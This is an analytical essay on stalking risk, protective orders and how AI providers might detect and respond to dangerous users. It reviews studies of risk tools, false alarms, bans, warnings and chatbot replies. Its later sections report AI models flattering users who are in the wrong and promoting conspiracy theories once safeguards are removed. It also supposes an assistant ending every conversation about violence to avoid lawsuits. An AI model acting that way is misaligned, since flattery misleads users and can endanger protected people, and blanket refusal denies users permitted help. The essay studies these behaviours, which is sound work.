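The figures are higher for former partners. According to Meloy (2002), the rate of violence among stalkers who had been sexually intimate with the victim usually exceeded 50%, and some research groups found 67%, 78% and 89%. But researchers often find stalkers through courts and psychiatric clinics, which tend to see the worst cases. *Characteristics and Consequences of Intimate and Non-Intimate Partner Stalking in Lithuania* (Jarutienė, Laurinaitytė and colleagues, 2025) used a representative sample of 1,517 adults. Of the 102 who reported stalking by a current or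 former partner, 21 (about 21%) said it had included physical violence. An AI provider's users are more like the general public than a clinic's patients, so the Lithuanian figure is probably the better guide, although it comes from a small number of victims.

A past relationship with the victim is one of the most consistent signs that a stalker may become violent. Rosenfeld also found that violence was linked to threats, substance abuse and a history of violence. Threats are a useful sign, but they are very common. *Understanding Verbal Violence Perpetration Among Intimate Partner Stalkers* cites research in which 30% to 73% of stalking cases involved threats, so many people who threaten a victim never attack.

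The evidence on other signs is less consistent. Rosenfeld associated violence with not having a psychotic disorder, while the larger analysis associated it with having one. *Police-Identified Psychological Distress, Substance Use, and Physical Violence* found that in Belgian police reports, the risk of violence was 4.7 times greater when the stalker was a former partner who abused drugs or alcohol. It also describes research that linked serious violence to the absence of substance use.

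Access to a gun matters most for the risk of death. In a 2003 study, Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared murdered women with other abused women in 11 American cities and found that an abuser's access to a gun raised the risk of murder about fivefold. A user who asks an assistant about ammunition may be going hunting, but the question is more worrying if he has also been writing about his ex-wife's new boyfriend.

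### How professionals assess risk

Professionals usually combine such signs with a structured tool. The Danger Assessment, which Campbell first developed in 1986, estimates the risk that an abusive partner will kill a woman. She answers 20 weighted yes-or-no questions. They cover whether her partner owns a gun, has a job or has threatened to kill her, according to Alliance for HOPE's *Danger Assessment* (2019). EMERGE, a collection of research measures, lists other questions about whether he spies on her or has threatened suicide, and whether she believes he is capable of killing her. A score of 18 or more means extreme danger.

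Researchers often measure the accuracy of tools that predict partner violence by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to be violent scores higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment* averages earlier results and reports an AUC of 0.618 for the Danger Assessment and 0.667 for the best of the five tools it compares, a Canadian one designed for police. These tools are only a little better than guessing. A victim's own estimate of her danger is about as accurate, which is a good reason to take a notice of abuse seriously.

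The Stalking Risk Profile is for people who have already stalked someone. A psychologist or psychiatrist first decides what kind of stalker the person is, for example someone angry about a breakup or someone who believes a stranger loves him. The clinician then rates between 32 and 40 risk factors and judges the risks of violence, continued stalking and renewed stalking as low, moderate or high.

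*The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* (2026) tested these judgments on 217 people assessed at a Melbourne clinic, using police charges over the next four years. Only nine people were charged with a violent attack on the same victim. The clinicians had given all nine a moderate or high rating for violence, but they had given the same ratings to about half of those who weren't charged with violence. Around nine in ten people with a moderate or high rating did not face such charges.

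Some of the high ratings may look mistaken only because the clinic and probation officers acted on them and prevented an attack. Victims also don't report all stalking to the police, so some people who seemed harmless may have kept stalking without being charged. Even so, trained clinicians who had interviewed these people and read their criminal records could not tell which of the ones they worried about would be violent.

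With another tool, the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management, assessors' overall ratings did worse. *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)* (Coupland, Storey and colleagues, 2022) followed 100 offenders for an average of more than 13 years, and 45 came to the attention of the police for stalking again. Adding up the risk factors helped to predict which offenders these would be, but the overall ratings did not. *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking* notes that this was true at five, ten and 20 years.

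A reviewer at an AI company has much less information than any of these assessors. The Danger Assessment relies on the victim's answers, but a respondent's chats contain only his account of her. He may not mention that he once choked her, or he may describe it as an argument. The reviewer usually can't see his criminal record, talk to his family or find out whether he owns the guns he mentions, as in Darren Zhou's case.

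Chats contain some information that a clinician rarely gets. A man who knows that a psychologist is assessing him has reason to seem calm, but he may tell an assistant exactly what he is thinking and ask for help with each step of a plan. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes up for the information that chats lack, and a tool designed for interviews can't be used on a chat log without changes.

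### What fixation adds

Threat assessors judge whether someone who has alarmed others is likely to attack. They treat fixation as a warning sign, but seldom as a sufficient one. In 2012, Meloy and several colleagues listed fixation among eight "warning behaviors", along with preparing for an attack and telling a third party about it. They described fixation as a preoccupation that gets worse over time. An assessor would worry about a man who talked about his ex-wife more each month, described her in harsher terms, and lost his job or his friends because of his preoccupation.

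Much of the research on fixation starts with people who attacked someone and looks back at their histories. From this, researchers can learn that many attackers were fixated, but not how many fixated people never attack anyone, which is what a provider would need to know.

Some police forces have units for fixated people. Forensicare (2021), a forensic mental health service in the Australian state of Victoria, describes contributing its expertise to the Victorian Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where clinicians and police officers assess cases together. The model began in Britain with people fixated on politicians and the royal family. Lessons from those cases don't always apply to former partners. For example, people who attack public figures seldom threaten them directly beforehand, while a threat from a former partner is a meaningful warning.

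An assistant with a long history of chats could in principle notice a worsening fixation earlier than a clinician who meets the user once. If a man mentioned Anna twice a week in March and 40 times a day in June, the change would be easy to measure, but it might only mean that he had started using the assistant more. The count also wouldn't show whether he was planning to confront Anna or trying to get over her, so someone would have to read what he wrote.

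### What software can detect

Language models understand messages much better than older software does, but recent tests suggest that they differ in what they classify as abuse. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 475 posts from a relationship advice forum, using four versions of each post that varied the genders of the two people. Asked whether each post described partner violence, models from OpenAI and xAI answered yes for roughly 12% to 20% of the posts, while models from Google and Meta answered yes for about 30% to 40%.

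The genders of the victim and abuser also affected the answers. Meta's model found partner violence in 40% of the posts when both people were women, but in only 31% when the victim was a man and the abuser a woman. All four models were less likely to find abuse of a man if the abuser was a woman than if the abuser was a man. A provider that relied on such a model might miss some female stalkers. The researchers had no expert judgments to compare with the answers, so the test can't show error rates or which model was most accurate. Newer models may do better.

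Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports error rates, but for other kinds of harm. A software company paid for the test, which measured how well a commercial safety system called Tuteliq Detect recognized bullying, romance scams and four other harms. Language models wrote the 2,332 test cases. In English, the system flagged 88.6% of the harmful cases and 1.3% of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless cases were deliberately difficult, such as a threatening message with its harmful parts removed.

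The system did less well with subtle messages than with blatant ones, and with conversations than with single messages. In romance scams, it caught only about 59% of "love bombing", in which someone overwhelms the victim with affection. This is discouraging because stalkers also send affectionate messages. Detection fell to 19 of 28 harmful cases when the text came from a model family that had not written most of the test, which suggests the main figure is too high. Real stalkers may be even harder to detect, since none of the messages came from real people.

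Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks chats are in some ways easier to judge than search queries because they contain much more context. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times article, Marple says the false positives include fiction, fantasy, and convincing threats that researchers make up to test the chatbot. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, describes looking beyond the message to where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere, and whether he appears able to carry out the threat. Human reviewers can do some of this work, but only if the number of cases is manageable.

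### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

Even an excellent detector can flag mostly harmless users when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of dangerous users) and a specificity of 99.9% (it does not flag 99.9% of harmless users). It flags 900 dangerous users and 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,999 people. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are dangerous, is 900 divided by 10,899, or about 8%.

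Now suppose the provider uses the detector only on 10,000 respondents who have disclosed an order, and that 500 of them mean to breach it. The detector flags 450 of the 500 and only about ten of the other 9,500, so about 98% of its flags are right. The same detector's flags are more often right here because one in 20 of these users is someone it should find, compared with one in 10,000 of the general users.

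But a specificity of 99.9% is probably unrealistic for this group, because harmless respondents also write about their former partners, complain about the judge and ask where they are allowed to go. If the detector mistakes 5% of them for people who mean to breach an order, it flags 475 harmless respondents, and the positive predictive value falls to about 49%.

| Users examined | Users to find | Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
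|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million general users | 1,000 dangerous | 99.9% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10,000 respondents | 500 who mean to breach | 99.9% | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| 10,000 respondents | 500 who mean to breach | 95% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10,000 respondents | 50 who mean to be violent | 95% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

In the last row, the provider is looking for planned violence instead of planned breaches. If only 50 of the 10,000 respondents intend violence, the positive predictive value is back to about 8%. Knowing about an order therefore helps much more in deciding whether to draft a letter than in deciding whether to call the police.

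All these numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. If 2,000 of the 10,000 respondents meant to breach their orders, which is closer to the yearly breach rate in New South Wales, about 82% of the flags would be right even with the lower specificity. But someone who breaches an order in October may not have planned to when he mentioned the order in May. The calculation also assumes that the detector catches the same share of dangerous people in each group. It further assumes that the provider knows which users are respondents, but a respondent who plans an attack may avoid mentioning the order.

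The error rates from Tuzhykov's test would give much worse results among general users. If 1,000 of about 10 million users were dangerous, a system that caught 88.6% of them and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the rest would flag 886 dangerous users and about 130,000 harmless ones. Less than 1% of the people it flagged would be dangerous. The real false positive rate might be lower than on a test full of difficult cases, because most users don't write about anything resembling stalking.

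Repeated scanning also raises the chance that a harmless user will be wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 and someone has 100 such conversations a year, the chance of at least one false flag that year is about 9.5%, provided the errors are independent. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would eventually close many harmless users' accounts.

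A low positive predictive value can still be acceptable if the next step is mild. One full-time reviewer, spending ten minutes on each case, could read the 10,899 flagged cases in the first example in about a year. This would be a reasonable way to find 900 dangerous people, although 9,999 others would have a stranger read their chats. Sending police to all 10,899 homes would be indefensible.

### Orders and notices that mislead

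Some orders end soon after they begin. In New South Wales, 75% of the 52,230 applications finalized in 2025 led to a final order, according to BOCSAR. Applicants withdrew or courts dismissed 24% before a hearing, and courts dismissed another 1% after one. Since most respondents there first receive a temporary order, many respondents in the other 25% of cases were probably under an order that never became final. Police make 98% of the applications there, so the figures may differ in California or Pennsylvania, where victims usually apply themselves.

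A withdrawn application doesn't prove that the accusation was false, because the victim may be afraid to testify, have gone back to the respondent, or have moved away. An assistant should still treat an ex parte order as binding while it is in force, but a provider that keeps a record of one should check after the hearing date whether it is still in force.

An expired order is also ambiguous. The respondent may have obeyed it for three years and moved on, or the protected person may have let it lapse because she couldn't face him in court again.

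Mutual orders restrain both people, even if only one of them has been violent. Under US federal law, other states don't have to enforce the part that restrains the person who asked for the order unless the respondent filed a separate request and the court found that each side deserved protection. An assistant that hears about a mutual order from a victim should help her comply with it without assuming that she is dangerous.

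Some abusers ask for a protective order in retaliation, or to get to court first. A man who expects his wife to apply on Monday could go to court on Friday, describe her as violent and get an ex parte order. There are few reliable figures on how often this happens. Judges catch some of these applications at the full hearing, but the order could cause the wife serious trouble in the meantime.

An abuser who has obtained a protective order against his victim could use it to get her suspended from an AI service. Suppose she has been using an assistant to log his threats and prepare for the hearing. He sends the provider a notice of abuse with a copy of his order, and the court clerk confirms that the order is genuine. If the provider suspends her account automatically, she may lose the log just before she needs it. A reviewer would find a record of his threats and no attempts to contact him.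 Even if the provider restricts an account, it should let the user download her records.

Someone can send a false notice without having a protective order. A stalker might claim that his victim is harassing him because she has told her friends about him, and his report could sound more organized than hers. The provider should compare the notice with the activity on the account, and be suspicious of a sender who mainly wants to know what the other person has been writing.

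Threat-detection software may also flag survivors. "He said he'd kill me if I went to the hearing" contains a threat, but the user is the person in danger. In Tuzhykov's test, the system flagged none of 126 victims' accounts of past incidents. It flagged 90% of the victims who described ongoing harm, which counted as correct because a moderator might be able to help them. The test therefore doesn't show whether the system could tell a stalker from the person he was stalking. Providers need to make that distinction if they respond to flags by closing users' accounts rather than offering help.

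A dangerous user can also claim to be writing a novel. A thriller might well have a narrator who waits outside his ex-wife's office with a gun. Real addresses, a real name and questions about this Friday's traffic would make the claim harder to believe. If the user has also disclosed a protective order and the character has the protected person's name, a reviewer should read the conversation even if the user insists it is only a story.

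### Dangerous users without an order

Most stalking victims have no protective order. In a national US telephone survey, only 28% of women and 10% of men who had been stalked had obtained one. *Intimate Partner Stalking/Pursuit* cites an estimate that stalkers targeted about 3.4 million Americans in a single year, so a provider that looked only for users under orders would miss many stalkers.

A protective order also tends to come after the harassment has begun. Brett Dadig was harassing the woman from the Pilates studio before she got her emergency order, and during that time he could truthfully have told ChatGPT that he was under no order involving her.

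A friend or relative may notice the danger first. A woman might write to an assistant, "My brother is driving to his ex's house and he's furious." Tuzhykov's system flagged only 64% of such reports, compared with 95% of messages from the people causing harm. The test didn't use the settings that the system offers for these reports, so it might flag more of them in practice. But a detector that concentrates on messages from dangerous people could easily miss the sister's, which may be the only warning if her brother doesn't use an assistant.

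## Whether orders, account bans, warnings and replies reduce harm

A provider that correctly identifies a dangerous user may still respond in a way that doesn't help the person he is pursuing, or that makes things worse. Researchers have studied protective orders for decades and have tested chatbots' replies in large experiments, but those experiments did not involve people subject to such orders. There is much less evidence about what a stalker does after an AI company bans or reports him.

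### Protective orders

*Civil Protection Orders and Risk of Subsequent Police-Reported Violence* (Holt, Kernic and colleagues, 2002) followed all 2,691 women in Seattle who, during a 17-month period, reported violence by a male partner or former partner to the police and had no recent final protection order. The study used court records to identify which women then obtained an order and police records to find new incidents over the next year. Police recorded new physical abuse against 13.5% of the women and new psychological abuse, such as threats and harassment, against 12.3%.

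Holt and colleagues found that final orders were associated with an 80% reduction in reports of physical violence. While a two-week temporary order was in force, the risk of reported psychological abuse was four times as high as without an order, but they found no increase in physical abuse.

Some of that increase may be retaliation. But women often ask for an order because harassment is getting worse, so those two weeks might have been bad even without the order. An order also gives a woman a new reason to call the police about a text message, since the text is now a breach.

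The 80% figure has a similar problem. Women whose partners had assaulted or injured them in the first incident were less likely to seek an order, so the men under orders may have been less violent to begin with. The researchers adjusted for the type of offense and whether the couple lived together, but couldn't adjust for anything the police hadn't recorded. Five of the women died in homicides, with no difference by order status, but five deaths are too few to tell whether orders prevent killings.

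Holt's team also interviewed 448 Seattle women roughly one month, five months and nine months after an incident. The table gives odds ratios from *Do protection orders affect the likelihood of future partner violence and injury?* (2003) for the period between the last two interviews. An odds ratio of 0.3 means that the odds of an outcome were 30% as high for women with orders as for women without them.

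| Outcome | Women who obtained an order | Women who kept one throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Contact by the abuser | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Threats with a weapon | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Injury | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Medical care after abuse | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These results are encouraging because they don't depend on police reports, but they probably overstate how well orders work. A court order alone is unlikely to cut the odds of weapon threats by 97%. The figures for women who kept their orders are especially likely to be inflated, since a woman may drop an order that isn't working. *Civil Protection Orders and Subsequent Intimate Partner Violence and Injury* (Holt, 2004) reports that only 60.4% of eligible women took part, and that women who sought orders were more likely to have a job and less likely to be living with the abuser. Holt accepts that unmeasured differences could explain the results.

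An order may also have no effect if nobody delivers it to the person it restrains. *Do Protection Orders Protect?*, a review article, cites an estimate that 17% of California's orders go unserved, so the police can't enforce them.

Evidence on retaliation after service is thin. In interviews for *The Efficacy of Family Protection Orders in Papua New Guinea*, applicants said that 16.9% of respondents were angry about the order and 11.9% reacted furiously or made threats. Most applicants who obtained an order still said that the abuse stopped or decreased, at least in the short term. In *Restraining Orders among Victims of Intimate Partner Homicide* (2008), Katherine Vittes and Susan Sorenson found that 11% of the women in their study who were killed by male partners had obtained a restraining order. About a fifth of those women died within two days of getting it. That is only a handful of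 women, and leaving a violent man is dangerous with or without an order.

Orders that take away guns may do more. *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order* followed 679 Californians whom courts had disarmed, mostly after threats against other people. While the orders were in force, the arrest rate for firearm violence was about a fifth of what it had been in the six months before, and it stayed low afterward. But courts issue these orders when someone is in crisis, and many crises would have passed anyway, so the orders may not explain the whole drop.

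Final orders probably help many victims, although by less than the Seattle figures suggest. This supports having an assistant help a protected person prepare for the hearing that turns an ex parte order into a final one. It is much weaker evidence that an assistant prevents abuse by refusing to write a respondent's letter, because a refusal lacks the threat of arrest that gives an order its force.

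### Account bans

Most research on bans concerns social media. In 2015, Reddit closed several abusive forums, including one that mocked fat people and another that attacked Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) that many members of these two forums left Reddit, and that those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. But the researchers did not track what the members who left did on other sites.

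In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both became less active, but the members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, became more hostile. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Shiza Ali and colleagues found that people whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended became more active and more toxic on Gab, a site with looser rules, but had a smaller potential audience there.

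Reducing a user's audience through a ban helps a lot when the harm comes from reaching many people, but a stalker may want to reach only one person. If a ban makes him angrier and he still has his victim's phone number, she may be worse off. He can also open an account with another assistant within minutes.

But another assistant would not be a perfect substitute. Jane Doe's former boyfriend said he had spent thousands of hours giving ChatGPT information that changed its assessment of his sanity. A new assistant would have lacked that history and might again have described him as unwell, although he could have pasted in his old reports.

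People can also become attached to a chatbot, which makes a ban riskier. In 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that many users mourned the change as they might mourn a partner, and wrote more about poor mental health. A man like Brett Dadig, who called ChatGPT his best friend, might react to a ban in the same way and blame the woman he thinks reported him.

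There seems to be no published study of stalkers who lost access to an AI assistant. OpenAI knows which users it has banned, but it usually can't tell whether a banned user then went to someone's house.

### Warnings

Justice Clark predicted in his *Tarasoff* dissent that requiring therapists to warn potential victims would increase violence. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested this with homicide rates from states that adopted such laws at different times. Edwards used a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself over time so that lasting differences between states don't affect the result, to estimate whether homicides rose more where a duty took effect than where it didn't. Edwards estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%.

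The proposed explanation is that, as Clark feared, patients may avoid treatment that would have kept them from violence, and that therapists may avoid the riskiest patients. A therapist who never meets a dangerous person can't be liable for failing to warn about him. Edwards described the therapists' incentive in a 2010 draft. A blog reposted the draft's abstract as *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010). If that headline reported the draft correctly, the estimate fell by almost half before publication.

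There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figure. In a state with 1,000 homicides a year, a 5% increase would mean 50 more people killed because someone avoided therapy or a therapist avoided treating him. That seems like a lot, and we can't tell from state homicide rates whether this happened in any of the cases. Many of these laws also date from the 1980s and 1990s, when crack cocaine was driving up homicides in different places at different times.

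It is also hard to say which states had a mandatory duty. Edwards counted 33, including some whose courts had only said they were prepared to impose one. Herbert and colleagues had counted 27 in 2002. In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that fixed-effects models can give misleading answers when places adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years. Edwards may still be right, but someone should rerun the analysis with newer methods.

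The finding only partly applies to AI companies. Someone who avoids a therapist loses treatment, while a respondent who stops confiding in ChatGPT may lose very little, or may be better off if the chatbot was agreeing with him. A therapist might turn away risky patients in advance, but an AI provider can't easily do the same with users. The nearest equivalent would be an assistant that protected the company from lawsuits by ending every conversation about violence, including those that might have calmed someone down.

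There is little direct evidence on police welfare checks that follow a tip from a technology company. The closest evidence comes from programs in which officers return to a home after a domestic violence call, often with a victims' advocate. Robert Davis, David Weisburd and Bruce Taylor combined studies of these programs in *Effects of Second Responder Programs on Repeat Incidents of Family Abuse* (2008). Visited households were slightly more likely to call the police again, but victims did not report less abuse in surveys. A single visit may make a victim trust the police more without changing how the abuser behaves.

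Women seem to act on a warning that comes with help. In *The Oklahoma Lethality Assessment Study* (2015), Jill Messing and colleagues evaluated a program in which police officers asked women about signs of danger, warned those at high risk, and put them on the phone with an advocate. These women took more steps to protect themselves, such as applying for a protective order or hiding a partner's weapons, than women the police had dealt with before the program began. They also reported less frequent and less severe violence several months later. The researchers did not assign women at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

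A warning can also feel like a burden to the person it is meant to protect. Police in England and Wales can tell someone about a partner's violent past. Katerina Hadjimatheou's article on this scheme, *Social Care Told Me I Had To* (2022), describes how a disclosure can leave a woman feeling responsible for ending the danger herself, particularly when social workers expect her to leave. An email from an AI company could easily have the same effect if it doesn't give her an advocate to call.

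### Replies that flatter the user

Experiments on replies provide stronger evidence than there is on bans and warnings, because researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

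They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Some got a version told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the rest got one with the opposite instructions. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship than the others did. In separate experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum, read either a flattering or a critical reply, and wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read flattering replies, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read critical ones.

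Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons had no neutral assistant, so flattery could have made people more certain or criticism could have made them less certain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Users of the flattering assistant felt more certain than users of one that challenged them, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Criticism therefore probably explains a good part of the earlier result.

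Over the three weeks, people who got the flattering assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who got the neutral one, scoring 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70. But when another 500 people tried all three assistants, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. A respondent who has lost his family and wants someone to talk to may well choose it too.

A disclaimer is unlikely to solve this. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 2,610 participants a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, but it did not reliably make them less sure of themselves or more willing to make amends.

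In protective order cases, a more basic problem is that these experiments treat willingness to repair a relationship as a good result. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists the three statements that participants rated. Two are "I should apologize for what happened" and "I should do something after this incident to make it better", and the third is about changing something in oneself.

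Agreeing with all three statements is healthy for two coworkers who have argued, but a man under a no-contact term who strongly agrees with the first two may be about to break the law. An assistant that makes him feel guilty could prompt him to take flowers to his ex-wife's home, while one that assures him he did nothing wrong might leave him resentful but at home. The more critical assistant would score better in the experiment and could still cause more breaches. Logan's interviews with women whose former partners had breached orders suggest that this danger is realistic.

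Only the third statement works well under an order, because he can change himself without contacting her. A better test would measure whether he accepts that the order applies to him and whether he plans to contact her. It would also measure the effect of the assistant agreeing that she secretly wants to hear from him, a kind of flattery the experiments didn't isolate.

### Replies that calm or correct

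An assistant may be able to calm someone down. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) asked 1,208 workers to describe something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged them to see the event differently, for instance by considering that a rude colleague might have personal problems. Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale.

The study had no group that simply waited, so some of that anger might have faded on its own, particularly since participants had just written about what upset them. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. Among people who knew they were talking to AI, anger fell by 0.92 points with reappraisal alone and by 1.18 when the chatbot also acknowledged their feelings. An assistant can therefore tell a respondent that it makes sense to be upset about losing his home without agreeing that his ex-wife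 deserves to suffer for it.

A trial with a better comparison had a weaker result. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 258 people in relationships either to talk to a chatbot therapist or to write about a conflict from a neutral person's point of view. Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, and on most of them the chatbot did no better than the writing task. The researchers had excluded anyone who reported domestic violence, and the chatbot still missed some possible safety concerns. The respondent to a protective order might benefit as much from the writing task, though he may be more likely to use ChatGPT.

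Assistants can also weaken false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments on why people changed their minds about conspiracy theories after talking with a model. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect changed little when the model's replies were half as long, or when participants knew in advance that it would try to persuade them. It became much weaker only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without facts or arguments.

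Facts are harder to use against a false belief about a private person. An assistant can draw on millions of pages about the moon landing, but it has only the user's account of Anna to judge whether she still loves him. People with a fixed delusion may also be harder to persuade than the volunteers in these experiments. Some of a respondent's false beliefs are about the law, and those are easier to correct. If he thinks the order stopped applying when Anna texted him first, the assistant can explain that only a judge can change it.

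The same ability to persuade can do harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested it on people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A model with its safeguards removed lowered their belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favor. Ordinary GPT-4o was almost as good at promoting the theories. Telling it to use only accurate information cut its effect by roughly two-thirds, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The accuracy instruction would help less with a respondent, because a model can't check most of what he says about his ex-wife.

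### The studies that are missing

To test whether protective orders reduce harm, researchers need to compare victims who differ only in whether they got one. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges grant final orders more readily than others. Researchers could follow the people who applied, interview them and check police records. If applicants assigned to judges who grant fewer orders were just as safe a year later as the other applicants, most of the benefit in the Seattle studies would have been due to the kind of people who apply rather than to the orders. Helping people obtain final orders would then look less useful for preventing violence.

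Providers could study bans by comparing borderline cases. If reviewers score each account and suspend everyone above a set score, users just above and just below it should be similar. An independent team could compare later breaches of protective orders and arrests in the two groups, with safeguards for privacy. Fewer breaches and arrests among the suspended users would answer the worry that bans only move the harm elsewhere. If breaches rose in the first weeks after suspension, providers should prefer limits short of a ban.

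A study of warnings could begin with protected people who have sent a provider their order and agreed to receive warnings. The provider could introduce warnings in some regions before others, while reporting death threats to the police in every region. Researchers would need to count injuries and false alarms, including false alarms that led someone to move house. Advocates of a duty to warn should reconsider if the warnings caused a lot of disruption without reducing attacks, and opponents should reconsider if attacks fell and respondents kept using the service as before.

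To test whether replies reduce harm, researchers could recruit respondents at court and randomly give them either an ordinary assistant or one designed to help them comply with the order. Both assistants would have to refuse clearly dangerous requests. The main outcome should be breaches reported by protected people and the police, rather than respondents' remorse. If 20% of respondents normally breach an order within a year and the new assistant reduced this to 16%, a trial would need about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in serious violence from 2% to 1.6% would take about 17,000 in each group, so a first trial could realistically measure only breaches. If breaches were just as common in both groups, a provider could no longer say that refusing to help write a forbidden letter keeps anyone safe, but it could still refuse because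 it doesn't want to take part in a crime.
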